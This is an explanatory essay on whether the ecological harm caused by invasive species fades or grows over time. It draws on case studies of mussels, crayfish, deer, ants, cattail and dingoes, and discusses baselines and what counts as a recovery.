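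The recovery may also have causes unrelated to the mussels. All three lakes are in Belarus. Naroch and Myastro belong to the same group of lakes and were invaded only five years apart, so a regional change could have affected both at nearly the same stage of invasion. Lukomskoe became the cooling reservoir for a power station in 1969, shortly before the mussels appeared, and a fish farm that opened there in 1989 added large amounts of phosphorus. The analysis used data from Lukomskoe up to about 1992, so the fish farm may have contributed to the apparent recovery in the last few years of data. The partial recovery is probably real, because the three lakes followed fairly similar patterns, but its size is uncertain.

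### When quagga mussels follow

In Oneida and Balaton, quagga mussels reduced zebra mussels to low densities in about five years. The effects on the lakes grew. Chlorophyll fell further in all four lakes that quagga mussels invaded, and in Oneida, zooplankton declined and phytoplankton did not recover as it had in Belarus. The two mussels are closely related and feed in the same way, so a small change would have fit the expectation of Strayer and colleagues that distinctive invaders have the largest effects.

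Part of the reason is that there were more mussels. Karatayev and colleagues estimated filtration from the mass of mussels on each square metre of lake bed, assuming that a gram of mussel filters 40 millilitres an hour. Oneida's 804 grams of zebra mussels per square metre could filter 804 × 0.04 × 24 = 772 litres a day. The lake is 6.8 metres deep on average, so 6,800 litres of water lie above each square metre, and the mussels could filter about 11% of it daily. In the quagga period, there were 1,178 grams per square metre, enough to filter about 17% daily. In Balaton the mass of mussels more than quadrupled. Quagga mussels can live on soft mud and in deeper, colder water as well as on rocks, so they occupy ground that zebra mussels mostly leave empty.

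The calculation uses the same filtering rate for both species, so it does not account for quagga mussels continuing to feed in cold water. When quagga mussels dominated Oneida, the water was clearer and had less chlorophyll in early spring and late autumn than it had under zebra mussels, but not in the warmer months. Over the whole March to November season, a gram of quagga mussel had a larger effect on clarity and chlorophyll than a gram of zebra mussel. In the impact formula, both abundance and per capita effect increased.

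Competition theory explains why a replacement invader can do more harm than the original. Suppose zebra mussels need at least 3 units of algae in the water to maintain their numbers and quagga mussels need only 2. On their own, zebra mussels multiply until they have grazed the algae down to 3 units. Quagga mussels can still multiply at that level, and they continue until only 2 units are left and the zebra mussels starve. The invader that can live on the least food wins, so it also leaves the least for other species. Ecologists call this over-invasion and have recorded it in wasps, mosquitoes and foxes, among others.

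The consequences seem to have been far-reaching in Lakes Michigan and Huron. Spring blooms of diatoms, a group of algae with glassy shells, disappeared there only after quagga mussels arrived. Populations of salmon, lake trout and a burrowing crustacean called *Diporeia* were declining at the same time, and lake whitefish, which eat such crustaceans, declined afterwards.

The evidence that quagga mussels prevented a recovery is weaker than the evidence that they strengthened the effects. Only Oneida had data on phytoplankton and zooplankton mass from the quagga period, and the team assumed that the other three lakes had changed in a similar way. The lakes also differed before quagga mussels arrived. Zebra mussels could filter at most 7% of the water a day in the lakes that recovered, but 11% in Oneida and 40% or more in the Dutch lakes. Perhaps plankton can recover only when grazing is light,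 whichever mussel is responsible. Still, the effect in the cold months is hard to explain without quagga mussels.

### Algae that mussels reject

In Saginaw Bay, a shallow arm of Lake Huron, researchers did identify the algae, so the change in membership is easier to see. *Phytoplankton community composition of Saginaw Bay, Lake Huron* (Fishman, Adlerstein and colleagues, 2010) analysed 357 samples collected at eight stations between 1990 and 1996. Zebra mussels became widespread in the bay in autumn 1991. By 1994 the number of algal cells had fallen to about 40% of its earlier level, and it stayed there.

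In 1990, *Oscillatoria redekii* dominated much of the inner bay in spring and autumn. This shade-tolerant species is a cyanobacterium, one of a group of bacteria that live much like algae and that ecologists count with them. It had disappeared by 1991. In 1992 and 1993, diatoms and other cyanobacteria typical of clear, nutrient-poor water spread through the bay. In the summer of 1994, *Microcystis*, a cyanobacterium that can produce toxins, began to dominate parts of the inner bay, and it returned in the next two summers.

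Mussels can draw *Microcystis* colonies in with the water, but they spit some strains out alive instead of swallowing them. In *Zebra mussel (Dreissena polymorpha) selective filtration promoted toxic Microcystis blooms*, Vanderploeg, Liebig and colleagues measured how mussels fed on different strains and concluded that this selective feeding could explain the blooms. In *Causes of Phytoplankton Changes in Saginaw Bay*, a model by Fishman, Adlerstein and colleagues (2009) gave more weight to light. The mussels cleared the water, which harmed shade-loving species and helped those that tolerate bright light. They also returned phosphorus to the water through the summer, when algae could use it.

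Something other than the mussels may have removed *Oscillatoria*, which was already missing in the spring of 1991, months before the mussels became widespread. The survey also included only one year of data from before the invasion, although the algae of 1990 were broadly like those recorded in 1980.

A die-off of zebra mussels in Gull Lake, Michigan, provides better evidence that mussels favour *Microcystis*. After the mussels invaded in 1994, *Microcystis* rose from almost nothing to more than 15% of the phytoplankton. In August 2010 unusually warm water killed nearly all the mussels in the upper part of the lake, and they remained scarce until the summer of 2013. White, Sarnelle and Hamilton, in *Unexpected population response to increasing temperature*, found about 74% less *Microcystis* from 2011 to 2013 than when mussels were plentiful. *Microcystis* grows best in warm water and the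 period included the hottest year of the study, so temperature alone should have increased it.

The pattern also holds across lakes. Knoll, Sarnelle and colleagues surveyed 39 lakes in southern Michigan and found 3.6 times as much *Microcystis* in those with zebra mussels (*Invasive zebra mussels (Dreissena polymorpha) increase cyanobacterial toxin concentrations in low-nutrient lakes*). White and colleagues note that other bloom-forming cyanobacteria usually stay the same or decline when mussels arrive. The mussels therefore benefit *Microcystis* rather than cyanobacteria in general.

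It's less clear whether the total amount of algae in Saginaw Bay recovered. Lavrentyev (2014) reports that phytoplankton mass rebounded after its first decline and that *Microcystis* and similar species became increasingly dominant. Kashian, Dyble and colleagues (2014) report in *Dreissenid-induced changes in the Saginaw Bay phytoplankton community structure* that total abundance was more than 70% lower in 2008–2010, when quagga mussels dominated, than in 1990–1996, while cyanobacteria had more than tripled.

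Those last two figures are hard to reconcile with the earlier survey. Cyanobacteria made up roughly 29% of the cells that Fishman and colleagues counted in 1990–1996. If cyanobacteria had tripled, they alone would have equaled about 86% of the old total, yet the new total was supposedly below 30% of it. The studies must have measured abundance differently, perhaps one by cell volume and the other by cell number. Cyanobacteria gained in both later accounts, but the bay is not a secure example of a total that recovered.

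### Grasslands under livestock

A similar change happened where settlers introduced cattle, sheep and other hoofed animals. Before Europeans arrived, the main perennial plants in many of the world's grasslands were tufted grasses, which are easily damaged by grazing and trampling. Strayer and colleagues describe how species that withstand livestock largely replaced these grasses. In Australia, overgrazing by cattle led to a large increase in woody plants.

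Strayer and colleagues conclude that such shifts moderate a new herbivore's initially severe effect on plant mass and yearly growth. They give no figures for how much either recovered or how long it took. They also say that nobody yet knows how often such changes are strong enough to materially alter an invader's impact.

Unlike mussels, livestock have people to look after them. A wild herbivore that runs out of edible plants should become scarcer, which would give the sensitive species a chance to return. But a rancher can bring in feed or water and keep the herd at full size, so the animals may keep grazing the tufted grasses long after those grasses have become rare. Some of the change may also have happened within species, since certain North American grasses have become more tolerant of grazing.

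### Rusty crayfish in Wisconsin lakes

The rusty crayfish reached northern Wisconsin in the 1960s, partly in anglers' bait buckets. It eats snails and cuts down water plants, so it leaves few species to replace those it removes. In Trout Lake, the site of one of the best-studied invasions, Wilson (2004) found that snails fell from more than 10,000 per square metre to fewer than 5 in one of the first areas invaded. The number of plant species fell by up to 80% in places. The resident species of crayfish almost disappeared, but a count that didn't separate the species would have missed the loss, because rusty crayfish more than made up for them and the total kept rising.

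Researchers surveyed ten other lakes in the same region in 1987, 2002 and 2011. Baldridge and Lodge (2012) reported in *Short and long-term impacts and recovery potential for aquatic plant and snail communities* that the numbers of plant and snail species rose slowly where crayfish were declining. Where crayfish were increasing, most of the species loss occurred between 1987 and 2002. After that, the loss of plant species slowed and the number of snail species rose slightly.

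Szydlowski, Elgin and colleagues (2023) added a survey from 2020 and published the full results in *Long-term macrophyte and snail community responses to population declines of invasive rusty crayfish*. They measured crayfish numbers by setting traps overnight, baited with beef liver, and recorded plants along 25-metre lines on the lake bed. Earlier work had found little damage below 5 crayfish per trap (they counted only males, which the traps mostly catch), so they used that level to sort the lakes.

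| Lakes | Crayfish, 1987–2020 | Plants in 2020 | Snails in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three lakes | Low almost throughout | Used for comparison | Used for comparison |
| Plum, Little John | Low, then high in 2002 and 2011, then low | Similar to the low-crayfish lakes | Partly recovered |
| Spider, Little Star | Highest in 1987, then declining | Partly recovered | Partly recovered |
| Three lakes | High almost throughout | Still depressed | Still depressed |

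In all four surveys, plants and snails were scarcer and less varied in lakes where crayfish stayed abundant than in lakes with few crayfish. Resistant species did not make up the difference, even after 33 years. Plants and snails recovered where crayfish had become scarce, so crayfish abundance explains these recoveries much better than a shift toward resistant species does.

Snails probably lagged behind because they live on the plants and feed on the film of algae that covers them. Their recovery is also harder to judge, since snails declined over the years even in the low-crayfish lakes, possibly because the later surveys were done two or three weeks later in the summer, when many snails had bred and died. With only two lakes in each group where crayfish declined, the lack of a difference from the low-crayfish lakes doesn't show that the plants had recovered completely.

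Many of the original plants returned. In Plum Lake, wild celery and slender naiad were the two most common plants in 1987 and again in 2020, but not in the surveys between. Crayfish do more damage to delicate, branching plants such as watermilfoil than to plants like wild celery, whose leaves grow from the base. In Little John Lake, northern watermilfoil was the fourth most common plant in 1987, but nobody found it in 2020. This pattern does not always hold, since northern watermilfoil was one of the two most common plants in Plum Lake in 2011, when crayfish were still abundant.

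Nobody knows why the crayfish declined. In lakes without enough rocks to shelter under, they may have destroyed the plants that hid them from fish. If so, the plants' return could help the crayfish recover. Larson (2026), in *Is the rusty crayfish (Faxonius rusticus) a transient invader?*, reports that the crayfish have become smaller as well as scarcer, and that their impacts are fading. Larson also warns that other crayfish species may invade next. As with the quagga mussels, the next crayfish could be more destructive even if it closely resembles this one.

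### What replacement can restore

A community with new members can hold as many plants or as much algae as the old one and produce as much food each year. Production can stay about the same even when the amount of plants or algae falls. In Oneida Lake, zebra mussels reduced the mass of phytoplankton but also let light reach deeper water, where the remaining algae grew and divided faster, so total production by the phytoplankton hardly changed.

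A community can recover one function without recovering the others that used to accompany it. In the Belarusian lakes, zooplankton regained a smaller share of its losses than the phytoplankton it feeds on, possibly because the new algae were poorer food, though nobody has tested this there. Where *Microcystis* takes over, the water may contain plenty of algae but also more toxin. Shrubs can replace the plant mass that a grassland has lost without feeding the animals that ate the grass. Whether such a replacement counts as a recovery depends on what people wanted the community for.

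Replacement can't bring back the species that declined, which can regrow only from survivors or newcomers. Baldridge and Lodge (2014), in *Long-term studies of crayfish-invaded lakes reveal limited potential for macrophyte recovery*, searched the mud of the Wisconsin lakes and found seeds from at most a third of the plant species that grew there. They expected any regrowth to come mainly from patches of living plants on very soft mud, which crayfish avoid. The strong recovery by 2020 is consistent with that, though nobody traced where the new plants came from. In a lake with a firm bottom throughout, the crayfish might have left no such patches.

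## Impacts that persist or grow

Most field studies that compare old and new invasions find more damage at the older sites, unlike in the Wisconsin lakes, where plants returned once crayfish had become scarce. Iacarella and colleagues pooled plant experiments and also listed the few studies that had compared one invasive species' impact across places it reached at different times. Six of these were field studies, whose results depend on both the number of invaders and the effect of each individual.

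| Invader | What the researchers measured | Years since invasion | Impact at older sites | Invaders at older sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giant hogweed | Density of other plants | 11 to 48 | Rose, then fell | Fewer |
| Hybrid cattail | Diversity of microbes | 13 to 40 | Greater | No change |
| Hybrid cattail | Number of plant species | About 10 to 35 | Greater | More |
| Bloody-red shrimp | Diversity of zooplankton | 3 and 5 | Greater | Not measured |
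| Round goby (a fish) | Invertebrates caught | About 1 and 3 | Greater | More |
| Black-tailed deer | Number of plant species | Under 20 and over 50 | Greater | Not measured |

Impact rose with time in five of the six studies. Two of those five are on cattail, and the shrimp and goby studies cover only the first few years of invasion, when most invaders are still multiplying. The evidence that impact keeps growing for decades so far comes from only three studies of two species, cattail and deer.

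### Slow physical change

Hybrid cattail (*Typha × glauca*) is a tall marsh plant that has spread through wetlands around the Great Lakes and covers the ground with its dead leaves. Mitchell (2011), in *Cattail (Typha X Glauca) Invasion in Wetlands of the Great Lakes Region*, used 80 years of aerial photographs to date cattail stands at Illinois Beach State Park, on Lake Michigan. Within 10 years of invasion, plots in those stands had more than twice as much dead plant matter as uninvaded marsh, and within 25 years, plant diversity was down by more than half. The layer of organic soil was over 29 centimetres deeper where cattail had grown for more than 35 years than where it had grown for 10 years or less.

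If cattail produced all of that soil, the soil built up by roughly a centimetre a year, which is very fast for a wetland. Cattail may instead have first taken over the wettest hollows, where the organic layer was already deep. The loss of plants is easier to attribute to cattail, because a thick mat of dead leaves shades out seedlings. Mitchell expected the build-up to alter denitrification, the process by which microbes return nitrogen from the marsh to the air, but found no significant effect.

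Cattail may also change the soil in its own favour. Tuchman and Larkin (2009), in *Patterns of Environmental Change Associated with Typha x glauca Invasion*, found more nutrients and organic matter in invaded soil than in uninvaded soil, and suggested that these changes could favour cattail over native plants. Giant hogweed, by contrast, grew worse in soil from its older stands. The soil differences might arise simply because cattail prefers rich soil, but that would not obviously explain why they would widen as a stand ages.

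The reef-building worm *Ficopomatus enigmaticus* causes a similar build-up in Mar Chiquita, a brackish lagoon in Argentina. Its hard, chalky tubes pile up into reefs up to seven metres across. The worm had been in Argentina since at least 1943, yet the volume of living reef in the lagoon still grew by 50% between 1975 and 1999, to about 354,000 cubic metres. Schwindt, De Francesco and Iribarne (2004), in *Individual and reef growth of the invasive reef-building polychaete Ficopomatus enigmaticus*, report that many neighbouring reefs had merged into large platforms. Small reefs grew faster than large ones, so the expansion may slow as the reefs age.

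This impact can grow even if each worm builds no more than its ancestors did, because each generation adds tubes to those already there. Even if the worms built more slowly over time, the reef would expand every year as long as they added tubes faster than old ones crumbled. Whether this growth is harmful depends on the species affected. The living reefs change the lagoon's currents and mud, but they are also the main shelter for the young of a crab that lives there.

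### Deer on Haida Gwaii

In the late nineteenth century, people released Sitka black-tailed deer on Haida Gwaii, an archipelago off British Columbia. The islands had no wolves or cougars, and their only native deer were a small population of caribou that has since died out. The introduced deer swam to different islands at different times and never reached a few.

In *A natural experiment on the effects of high deer densities*, Stockton, Allombert and colleagues (2005) compared seven small islands of unlogged forest. They used growth rings in shrubs and scars left by rubbing antlers to estimate when deer arrived. On each island they recorded the plants in 15 circular plots, 10 near the shore and 5 in the interior.

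| Time with deer | Islands | Deer per square kilometre | Plant species found on each island |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 3 | 0 | 57 to 64 |
| Under 20 years | 2 | 21 to 30 | 48 to 49 |
| Over 50 years | 2 | 21 to 37 | 41 to 44 |

Plants covered more than 80% of the lower layers of the forest on the deer-free islands and less than 10% on the islands where deer had browsed longest. Deer were about as dense on the recently colonized islands as on those colonized earlier, so a growing herd doesn't explain the extra damage.

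The more likely explanation is that shrubs and trees take a long time to disappear. Deer removed many of the flowering herbs within 20 years, but large thickets of salal, the most common shrub, still stood in the forest interior. Browsing let light into the thickets, which put out dense new growth near the ground, but not enough to make up for what the deer ate. As old stems died, deer ate the young ones that would have replaced them, and after 50 years most of the shrubs were gone.

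Each group has only two islands, which is very few, but the table may understate the real loss. The two islands with the longest browsing are the largest of the seven and the closest to the main islands, and such islands normally have more plant species. Stockton and colleagues found 70 native plant species across the three deer-free islands and 65 across the four islands with deer. Few species had vanished altogether, but the affected plants grew in far fewer places.

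Keeping deer out helps plant communities, but slowly. Salt (2021), in *Take away the deer and more subtle effects on plant communities become apparent*, describes an experiment in which Chollet and colleagues fenced deer out of 25-square-metre patches of forest for 20 years. The number of plant species increased less than broader comparisons on the archipelago had led them to expect. They thought that the period might be too short or the patches too small. The Restoring Balance Project, which *Hakai Magazine* describes, is removing deer from whole islands and should provide a better test.

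### Extinction debt and invasion debt

Losses can also occur long after their cause. An extinction debt is the set of species that are still present but will die out because of a past event.

Suppose an invader kills every seedling of a long-lived native plant but leaves the 1,000 adults alone, and 3% of the adults die each year.

| Years since the invasion | Adults left |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
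| 20 | 544 |
| 50 | 218 |
| 100 | 48 |
| 227 | About 1 |

A species count would show no loss for more than two centuries, even though the plant stopped replacing itself in the first year. The invader did not become more destructive during that time. Removing the invader after 50 years would probably save the plant, so an extinction debt is a forecast that holds only if conditions stay the same.

Physical damage can also be delayed. Strayer and colleagues point out that when woody plants disappear from a slope, their dead roots may hold the soil for decades before serious erosion begins.

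An invasion debt is the spread still to come from species that people have already introduced. In *Regional invasion history and land use shape the prevalence of non-native species*, Liu, Essl and colleagues (2024) studied how long this spread takes by combining almost 10,000 local surveys with the dates when people first recorded non-native birds, mammals and plants in a region. Species that had been in a region longer were generally more likely to appear in a local survey. Colonization was fastest on cropland and in towns. Elsewhere it was slower, and the chance of finding a species, particularly a bird or plant, was still rising 200 years after its introduction.

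This finding concerns where species occur rather than how much damage they do, and a new arrival may do very little. Liu and colleagues also found that the non-native share of a local community depended significantly on residence time only for mammals. Their result mostly concerns the range term in the impact formula, and an expanding range can keep total harm growing even if the harm fades at each site.

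Some invaders also have little effect for decades before they spread. Haubrock, Everts and colleagues, in *The impacts of biological invasions*, cite an analysis of 197 non-native plants in which this lag ranged from 3 to 140 years. They also report that the killer shrimp, a predatory crustacean, took about 28 years to begin spreading widely in Europe. The New Zealand mud snail did the most harm in European waters about two decades after it was first detected, so a ten-year study that began when it arrived would have recorded only the increase in harm.

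### Ants that did not fade and a snake that ran out of birds

The fire ants in Texas declined within about 20 years, but the Argentine ant, *Linepithema humile*, has been in California since early in the twentieth century and shows little sign of declining. Menke, Ward and Holway (2017), in *Long-term record of Argentine ant invasions reveals enduring ecological impacts*, returned to 202 sites in northern California that researchers had first sampled 30 or 40 years earlier. The ant had spread to 17 more sites and apparently disappeared from 8. At 20 woodland sites along rivers, with invasions of different ages, native ants were less diverse wherever the Argentine ant had arrived, and the loss was about the same at older and newer invasions. A modest trend could easily go undetected in a sample of 20 sites, but a second comparison, between sites invaded at about the same time and sampled 21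 years apart, had the same result.

Farther south, the damage from Argentine ants grew. Building around San Diego has left patches of native scrub in steep canyons between the houses. In 2017 Achury, Holway and Suarez (2020), in *Pervasive and persistent effects of ant invasion and fragmentation*, trapped ants in 40 of these patches, using the same kind of trap in the same places and season as a 1996 survey. Argentine ants had risen from 41% to 91% of the ants caught, and the catch of native ants had fallen by 77%.

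Researchers sampled one patch, Rice Canyon, in eight years, and the number of native species in the traps fell from 14 to 4. The missing species included an army ant that feeds on the young of other native ants. One of the species it raids, which was common there in 1996, had also disappeared.

The native ants had also lost refuges from Argentine ants. In 1996 Argentine ants were uncommon more than 100 metres from the edge of a patch, but by 2017 they were abundant up to 200 metres in. Most canyons are too narrow to have much land farther than that from an edge. Two patches that kept relatively many native species are on higher ground that receives less street runoff, and Argentine ants do badly in dry soil.

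The winter before the second survey was fairly wet, which may have increased Argentine ant numbers in 2017. Only two patches lost a statistically significant number of native species. Both had many native species and were newly cut off by building in 1996. Traps in a large, unbroken reserve nearby caught no introduced ants, so the problem seems to depend heavily on the urban edge.

The per capita effect of Argentine ants also appears to have fallen in the San Diego data. In the curves that Achury and colleagues fitted, an extra 50 Argentine ants per trap was associated with half as many native species in 1996, but only 14% fewer in 2017. Trapping spots without Argentine ants had also become poorer, averaging about 1.5 native species instead of 2. The most sensitive species had probably already gone, leaving fewer for additional Argentine ants to remove, so the weaker effect is not good evidence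 of adaptation. Achury and colleagues suggest that the losses at spots without Argentine ants may reflect an extinction debt, or an earlier occupation by Argentine ants that later moved on.

An invasive predator can wipe out its prey before they evolve a defence. The brown tree snake reached the Pacific island of Guam around the end of the Second World War, probably in military cargo. The island's forest birds had no experience of a tree-climbing snake, and within about four decades most of the native species had disappeared from the wild there. The snake could also live on lizards and introduced rodents, so it kept preying on the birds even as they became scarce. It now kills very few native forest birds because so few are left.

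Damage can also last without such complete losses. Achury and colleagues cite the peacock bass, a predatory fish whose effects in Panama were still widespread up to 45 years after its introduction.

### How damage grows while each invader does less

The growing damage at field sites, such as the deepening losses found by Soto and colleagues and by Thakur and colleagues, is compatible with the pooled plant experiments. Losses can keep accumulating even as each invader becomes a slightly weaker competitor.

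Growing numbers of invaders partly explain why impacts persist or grow, but only two of the six field studies in the table found more invaders at older sites. On Haida Gwaii, plants kept declining even though the number of deer hardly differed between sites.

An invader can also be so abundant that a lower per capita effect makes no difference. Suppose 10,000 tree seedlings sprout each year on a square kilometre of forest with 30 deer, and each deer could eat 1,000 of them. The herd could eat 30,000, three times as many as there are. If the seedlings became tougher and each deer could eat only 500, the herd could still eat 15,000, so none would survive. The per capita effect would have to fall by more than two thirds before any seedlings survived, and the forest would then need decades to grow back.

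### What separates the two courses

Several conditions seem to determine whether harm fades or lasts, but they were inferred by comparing a small number of cases after the fact, and nobody has tested them together across many invasions. The Argentine ant gives good reason for caution, because the same invader can follow either course. In New Zealand cities, its populations have declined and native ants have apparently recovered.

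Native species should withstand an invader better if they have prior experience of similar species. The plants that survived best on Haida Gwaii included low grasses, whose growing points are close to the ground, out of reach of browsing. Biologists usually attribute this growth form to a long history with grazing animals. The taller dunegrass almost disappeared. But mainland forests on the same coast still have a dense shrub layer where wolves and cougars survive, so the lack of these predators on Haida Gwaii may matter as much as the plants' naivety.

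Generation time limits how soon native species can adapt. The black snakes in Australia had about 20 generations to respond to cane toads. Western red cedar can live for many centuries, and deer on Haida Gwaii eat most of its seedlings, so in 50 years it has had almost no chance to pass on a defence.

A refuge can give native species time to adapt or recover, provided it lasts. Water plants in the Wisconsin lakes probably survived on soft mud that crayfish avoided. On the larger islands of Haida Gwaii, plants survive on cliffs and in gullies that deer can't reach. The native ants of San Diego also had refuges in 1996, in the middle of the larger patches, but Argentine ants have since moved into many of them.

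Impacts also differ in how easily they can be undone. In the Belarusian lakes, algae had partly recovered within a couple of decades while the mussels were still there. Cutting down cattail would let in light but leave the deeper soil, and removing every snake from Guam would not bring back a bird that survives nowhere else.

Further invasions can cancel a recovery, as quagga mussels may have done in Oneida Lake. Two introduced ants absent from the 1996 survey in San Diego are now common there. In *Six decades of museum collections reveal disruption of native ant assemblages*, Booher, Gotelli and colleagues (2023) tracked Florida's leaf-litter ants over 54 years. Nine of the ten species that increased most were introduced, so native ants would still face eight of them if one became less abundant. Native ants that disperse seeds or hunt particular prey declined over the same period.

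## Whether a fall in measured impact is a recovery

Suppose an invader reaches a meadow with 40 native plant species and eliminates the 10 most sensitive within 20 years. The other 30 tolerate it. A team that first surveys the meadow in year 20 and returns in year 40 counts 30 species both times and reports no impact. Another team compares the year-40 count with a plant list from before the invasion and reports a 25% loss.

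Both teams counted correctly but used different baselines. A baseline is the state researchers compare a site with, and the answer for year 40 depends on which one they choose.

| Baseline | Species then or there | Species now | Apparent loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same meadow in year 20 | 30 | 30 | 0% |
| The same meadow before the invasion | 40 | 30 | 25% |
| An uninvaded meadow nearby that has lost 5 of the same 40 species to drainage | 35 | 30 | 14% |
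| The same meadow before the invasion, counting 10 non-native newcomers | 40 | 40 | 0% |

The year-20 baseline correctly shows that the rate of harm has fallen to zero, but it leaves out the accumulated loss. The oldest baseline can overstate the invader's effect. If drainage would also have removed five of the ten missing species from the invaded meadow, the invader's own effect is the 14% loss, and the 25% figure includes damage with another cause. Counting the newcomers hides the loss completely. Haubrock and colleagues note that ecologists sometimes call this kind of gain "pseudo-richness".

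A poor baseline can also make a recovery look like a disturbance. Rinderpest, an introduced cattle virus, killed about 95% of the buffalo and wildebeest in East Africa. After people brought the disease under control, both species recovered quickly, lions and hyenas increased, and gazelles and wild dogs declined. An ecologist whose records began during the rinderpest years might have taken the scarcity of wildebeest as normal and their return as an outbreak.

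### Four outcomes that can look alike

Suppose that by year 60 the meadow has 40 native species again. The ten lost species may have come back, or ten other natives may have moved in. The Jaccard index, a standard measure of how much two lists overlap, separates the two cases:

similarity = species on both lists ÷ species on either list

If the same ten species return, the similarity to the original list is 40 ÷ 40 = 1. If ten other species replace them, the similarity is 30 ÷ 50 = 0.6, although the number of species is the same. But the index ignores abundance, so it would also return to 1 if only one plant of each lost species were present.

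At least four different outcomes can appear as a decline in impact, and they need different data to tell them apart.

| Outcome | Data that would show it |
|---|---|
| The same species return | Names and abundances from before, during and after the impact, with uninvaded sites for comparison |
| The same species survive in altered form | Traits of old and recent specimens, and of offspring raised in the same conditions |
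| Other species take over their functions | Species lists, plus direct measurements of each function |
| The vulnerable species are gone | An old species list, and searches of refuges and the surrounding region |

The return of wild celery and slender naiad to the top of the plant list in Plum Lake, Wisconsin, is close to the first outcome. The red-bellied black snakes that now refuse cane toads are an example of the second. A species list would not show such a change, and a count of individuals might not either. Haubrock and colleagues point out that an invader can force native animals onto a narrower diet, leaving them less able to cope with the next disturbance, even if the numbers of animals and species stay the same.

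Ecological functions can recover even when native species do not. In the eastern Mediterranean, where warming has driven many native species to local extinction, fish and other animals from the Red Sea now make up about three quarters of Israeli trawlers' catch. They have largely replaced the fishery's former stock, but the native species have not returned. Introduced species do not always replace lost functions, however. Haubrock and colleagues cite a worldwide study of islands which found that introduced birds had not made up for the ecological roles lost when native birds died out.

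The disappearance of vulnerable species is the easiest outcome to mistake for a recovery, because a species that has gone can't decline any further. Závorka and colleagues raised this possibility for brown trout. A local search can't show whether such a loss is permanent, since a plant missing from one meadow may still grow in the next valley. Some of the species that remain may also be dying out already, a delayed loss known as an extinction debt.

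The collapse of an invader doesn't necessarily mean that the species it displaced have recovered. Ecologists once rated the green seaweed *Caulerpa cylindracea* the most harmful non-native species in the Mediterranean, but it collapsed in most areas after native herbivores began to eat it. Only surveys of the sea bed can show whether the species it displaced have returned.

### Naturalization and Europe's ancient arrivals

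*Naturalization and invasion of alien plants* (Richardson, Pyšek and colleagues, 2000) defines a naturalized plant as a non-native one that reproduces consistently and sustains its population over many life cycles without direct human help. This botanical definition does not refer to harm, although calling an old invader naturalized can sound like a statement that it no longer does any. A plant that depends on repeated introductions is only "casual". A naturalized plant becomes invasive when it produces reproducing offspring far from its parents, roughly more than 100 metres away in less than 50 years for plants that spread by seed.

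Neither definition mentions harm. Richardson and colleagues estimated that 50–80% of invasive plants have harmful effects, and all of those plants are also naturalized. They checked 157 papers, mostly about woody plants, and found that only 23% used "naturalized" in the conventional sense. Another 29% used it to mean "invasive", 25% used it to mean "non-native", and 8% used it only for plants established in natural or nearly natural vegetation. The rest gave too little detail to tell.

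In a looser sense, a species becomes naturalized when people start treating it as part of the local community. In the 1930s many people in Great Britain saw the introduced little owl as a threat, but ornithologists now cherish it. This change in opinion is not evidence that the owl's effect on its prey has changed. Haubrock and colleagues warn that acceptance of old introductions can lead people to disregard evidence of long-term harm, or even to try to conserve the introduced species.

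Botanists call plants that people brought to Europe in ancient times archaeophytes. Two of them, creeping thistle and tansy, have grown in central Europe for at least about 6,500 years. In *Impact of invasive and native dominants on species richness and diversity*, Hejda, Sádlo and colleagues (2021) grouped both with native plants and described them as fully integrated into the vegetation because their range and abundance no longer change rapidly, but the paper's species list labels them "invasive".

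Hejda and colleagues surveyed 19 plants that dominate Czech grassland and riverbanks, comparing plots where each was dense with nearby plots where it was sparse. In 4-by-4-metre plots, nine of the ten plants in the native group had significantly fewer species around them where they were dense. That group included two ancient arrivals, so at least one of them must be among the nine. Dense growth and a shortage of other species could have a common cause, such as rich soil, but the result is a reason not to assume that an integrated species is harmless. Nobody has a species list from before the thistle arrived, so we can't tell whether its impact was once greater or which plants disappeared early on.

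### The dingo

Australia's dingo is a harder case because it is a predator and because its legal status depends on the answer. Australian federal law treats species that arrived before 1400 as native, including the dingo, but some areas protect dingoes while others persecute them as pests. People probably brought dingoes to Australia about 4,000 years ago. *The Role of Socialisation in the Taming and Management of Wild Dingoes* gives archaeological evidence that they had arrived by roughly 3,100 to 3,350 years ago, and describes earlier dates based on genetics as contentious.

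In *When Does an Alien Become a Native Species?*, Carthey and Banks (2012) proposed using an ecological test instead of arbitrary dates to decide when an introduced species has become native. It should count as native once its native enemies are no longer naive, meaning that they recognize it and respond effectively. To test this for the dingo, they used its close relative, the domestic dog. They delivered 2,000 questionnaires to homes beside national parks in Sydney, where small marsupials called bandicoots visit gardens at night and leave cone-shaped holes when they dig for food.

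Carthey and Banks analysed 97 yards without pets, 52 with dogs and 36 with cats. Yards with dogs were less likely to have any bandicoot holes, and fresh holes appeared there less often and in smaller numbers. Yards with cats did not differ from yards without pets. Most owners kept their dogs indoors at night, so the dogs were probably not chasing the bandicoots away. Carthey and Banks concluded that bandicoots had come to avoid dogs after thousands of years with dingoes, but that less than two centuries with cats had not been long enough for them to avoid cats too. They acknowledged that cats wander, so cats may also visit yards whose owners don't have one.

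Tasmania is a useful comparison because dingoes never reached it and dogs arrived only about 200 years ago. In *Does Historical Coexistence with Dingoes Explain Current Avoidance of Domestic Dogs?*, Frank, Carthey and Banks (2016) surveyed 548 residents in and around Hobart and found no sign that bandicoots avoided dogs or cats, although 14 residents reported that dogs had killed bandicoots. This is evidence against the idea that bandicoots avoid dogs merely because they evolved alongside native marsupial predators, which lived in both regions.

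The results are consistent with bandicoots having learned or evolved to recognise dogs, but they don't establish it, because the comparison between the two cities has several weaknesses. The Hobart survey covered sightings and droppings but not holes, because residents might have confused bandicoot holes with those of other animals. Sightings were the only measure common to both surveys, and they were unrelated to dogs in both cities. The bandicoots in the two cities were also mostly of different species. In Sydney, only about one household in nine replied, and some dog owners may have blamed their dogs for holes that bandicoots had dug.

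#### What recognition can show

Even perfect recognition would show only that the surviving prey respond to the predator. Carthey and Banks write that prey must either die out or adapt, and either outcome would lead to a pass on their test. If a predator eliminates six of ten naive prey species and the other four learn to avoid it, every remaining species recognizes it.

Something similar may have happened on the Australian mainland. According to Frank and colleagues, researchers consider the dingo at least partly responsible for the mainland extinction of the Tasmanian devil, the thylacine (a large marsupial predator) and a flightless native hen. A test on today's bandicoots can't measure the dingo's effect on those animals.

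Recognition also doesn't guarantee that a population is doing well. Prey may recognize a predator and respond sensibly but still die because the predator hunts too well. And a bandicoot that avoids a yard loses a place to feed. Yellow-spotted monitors generally refuse cane toads in invaded areas, yet most of their populations there remain depressed, so recognition alone is not enough to show that the toad is becoming native there.

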